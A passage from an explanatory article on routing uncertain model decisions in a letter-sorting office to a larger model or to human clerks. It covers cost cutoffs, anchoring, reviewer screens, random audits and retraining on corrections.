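3. If the probability is below the cutoff, the 8-billion-parameter model writes a new answer. That answer stands unless its own estimate is too uncertain, in which case the person decides.

A case with an estimated probability of 0.6 goes to the larger model if the estimate is precise, and to the person if the true value could easily be 0.4 or 0.8.

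The larger model can also check the small model's answer instead of writing its own, which costs less because it produces less text. On easy science questions, a cascade with this check gained more than twice as much accuracy per unit of extra cost as sending every question to the larger model. Having the 1-billion-parameter model check its own answers showed no clear benefit. On medical questions, neither kind of check clearly helped.

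No people took part in the experiments. Instead, Fanconi and van der Schaar assumed that the person is always right, and they set the penalty for asking at a tenth of the penalty for an error. If we ignore computing costs, the office's cost rule then gives a cutoff of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. If the person got only 75% of the deferred cases right, the cutoff would be 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.65.

People also have limited time. Suppose a clerk needs four minutes to decide a letter carefully, so 300 letters take 20 hours, but the office has only 10 hours of clerk time. If the clerks spend two minutes on each letter and their accuracy falls from 98% to 80%, they get 240 right. If they instead take four minutes on each of the 150 letters the model is least confident about, they get 147 right. The model handles the other 150, and if it gets 70% of those right, the total is 252, so lowering the cutoff is better here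 than hurrying the clerks.

Much of the clerks' work is confirming choices that were already right, as with 180 of the 300 deferred letters. Good calibration doesn't prevent this. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives an example in which a well-calibrated model must withhold more than half of its right answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%. The need for review can also vary widely within one task. Tang and Zheng describe a study of crash reports in which reviewing 0.8% of the flagged records was enough for 90% precision overall, but some variables needed up to 72%.

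### How people read a model's answer

Clerks may also follow the model when they shouldn't. This is a form of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. In the example, a clerk who gets 98% right without help would make about four errors on the 180 letters that the model sorted correctly, so seeing the model's choice can prevent at most about four errors on those letters. If it also leads her to accept five wrong choices that she would otherwise have corrected among the other 120 letters, the office is worse off.

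*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how people judge a model's answers. The 301 participants read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the standard explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence, participants' estimates became more accurate and better separated right answers from wrong ones.

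This favors keeping the reasons in the record short. But Steyvers and colleagues never showed participants the model's numerical confidence, and most participants lacked expertise in the subjects. A clerk who knows what each unit does may rely less on the explanation. We also can't tell from the study whether a list of options helps her decide. We can't tell from *LoMASA* either, because Liu and Du simulated the sales cases and did not measure how people handled them.

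### What to pass on

The office can give the clerk three amounts of information with each deferred letter.

| What the clerk sees | Main benefit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The letter alone | her decision is independent of the model's | she takes longer, because she starts from all five answers |
| The letter, the options and their reasons | she can go straight to the relevant lines | she may overlook a unit that is not on the list |
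| The whole record | she is fastest when the model is right | she may accept a wrong choice |

For letters marked "unsure", a sensible default is to show her the options without the model's choice or confidence. The options should be in the office's fixed order, so their position doesn't reveal the choice, and the screen should let her pick any of the five answers. If the model listed only one option, showing it would reveal the choice, so she should see only the letter. Once she has recorded her decision, the screen can show the model's choice if it differs and let her reconsider. The program should store both her first and final answers.

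An officer handling an appeal should see only the letter and the reason for the deferral. If the screen already shows the model's choice and confidence, such as "housing, 0.95", the officer may be tempted to just approve that choice.

A larger model should normally get the letter without the first model's verdict, which is how Li and colleagues used GPT-6. They point out that a second model that sees the verdict has more information, but its errors then depend on the first model's. They did not test showing the verdict to the second model.

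The reasons also need checking before anyone reads them. In *LoMASA*, a program compares every number in a draft with the values the code calculated, and it found no invented numbers in 100 drafts. The letter office could require each reason to quote a few words from the letter and have a program confirm that the letter contains them. This would protect the clerk from invented facts, though it wouldn't prove that the quoted words led to the choice.

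The office can test these screens on its own clerks by assigning each deferred letter to a screen at random. It should compare the clerks' accuracy, the time they take, and how often they make the same wrong choice as the model. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 98% to 94% takes roughly 400 letters per screen. With three screens and 40 deferred letters a day, the test would last about six weeks.

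### Checking the letters that nobody deferred

Clerks see the letters the model defers, but not those it sorts itself. A unit that receives the wrong letter may send it back, but may also answer it badly or leave it in a pile. The office should regularly draw a random sample of the letters the model sorted itself and have clerks sort them again. The program should mix these with the deferred letters and show clerks only the letter, so that they can't tell which ones the model was sure about.

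If clerks find 5 errors in 100 such letters, the true error rate probably lies between 1.6% and 11.3%. With 20 errors in 400, the range narrows to 3.1% to 7.6%. A small monthly sample will therefore reveal a serious failure, but the office would need to pool several months to detect a gradual decline. A second language model is a poor substitute for the clerks, because Rao and Callison-Burch found that such models repeat most of the confident errors the sample is meant to catch.

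The office should also track how often the model defers and how often the fallback's decision differs from the model's choice, though neither number is easy to interpret alone.

| Change | Possible causes | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| More deferrals | a new kind of letter, or a different mix of the usual ones | read a sample of the deferred letters |
| Fewer deferrals, more errors in the random sample | the model is overconfident about new letters | grade recent letters and set the cutoff again |
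| Clerks change fewer of the model's choices | the model has improved, or the clerks are following it | compare with letters that clerks sort without the record |
| Clerks change more of the larger model's decisions | an updated model, or letters it handles badly | measure its accuracy on recent deferred letters |

### Training on the corrections

The clerks' decisions are useful as new training labels, but most concern letters that were hard for the model. Fanconi and van der Schaar update their system's cutoffs from similar feedback, and the system receives the right answer only when it passes a question to a person. In their simulations, the cascade still had a lower total of errors and costs than either model alone on three of four question sets. But feedback collected only from handed-over cases includes none of the answers the system gave with confidence, so it can't reveal confident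 errors.

The random sample can correct this imbalance. Suppose clerks label all 300 deferred letters, where the model was right on 180, and 70 of the 700 letters it decided itself, where it was right on 63. The model is right on 66% of these 370 letters, but on about 81% of all 1,000. A developer who trains the model's confidence on the 370 letters without weighting them will make it too low on average. Clerks labelled only one in ten of the letters the model decided, so each of those 70 should count ten times in training. The weighted accuracy is then (180 + 10 × 63) / 1,000 = 81%. But a single confident error in the sample also counts ten times, so the developer should collect several months of letters before retraining.

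The labels must also be independent of the model. If a clerk accepts a wrong choice because she saw the model make it, the archive records it as right, and the next version learns to make the same mistake with more confidence. The office should use as training labels only the decisions clerks made before they saw the model's choice, or the unit that finally dealt with the letter. It should keep part of every random sample and some of the deferred letters from the same period out of training, and use them to set the retrained model's cutoff.
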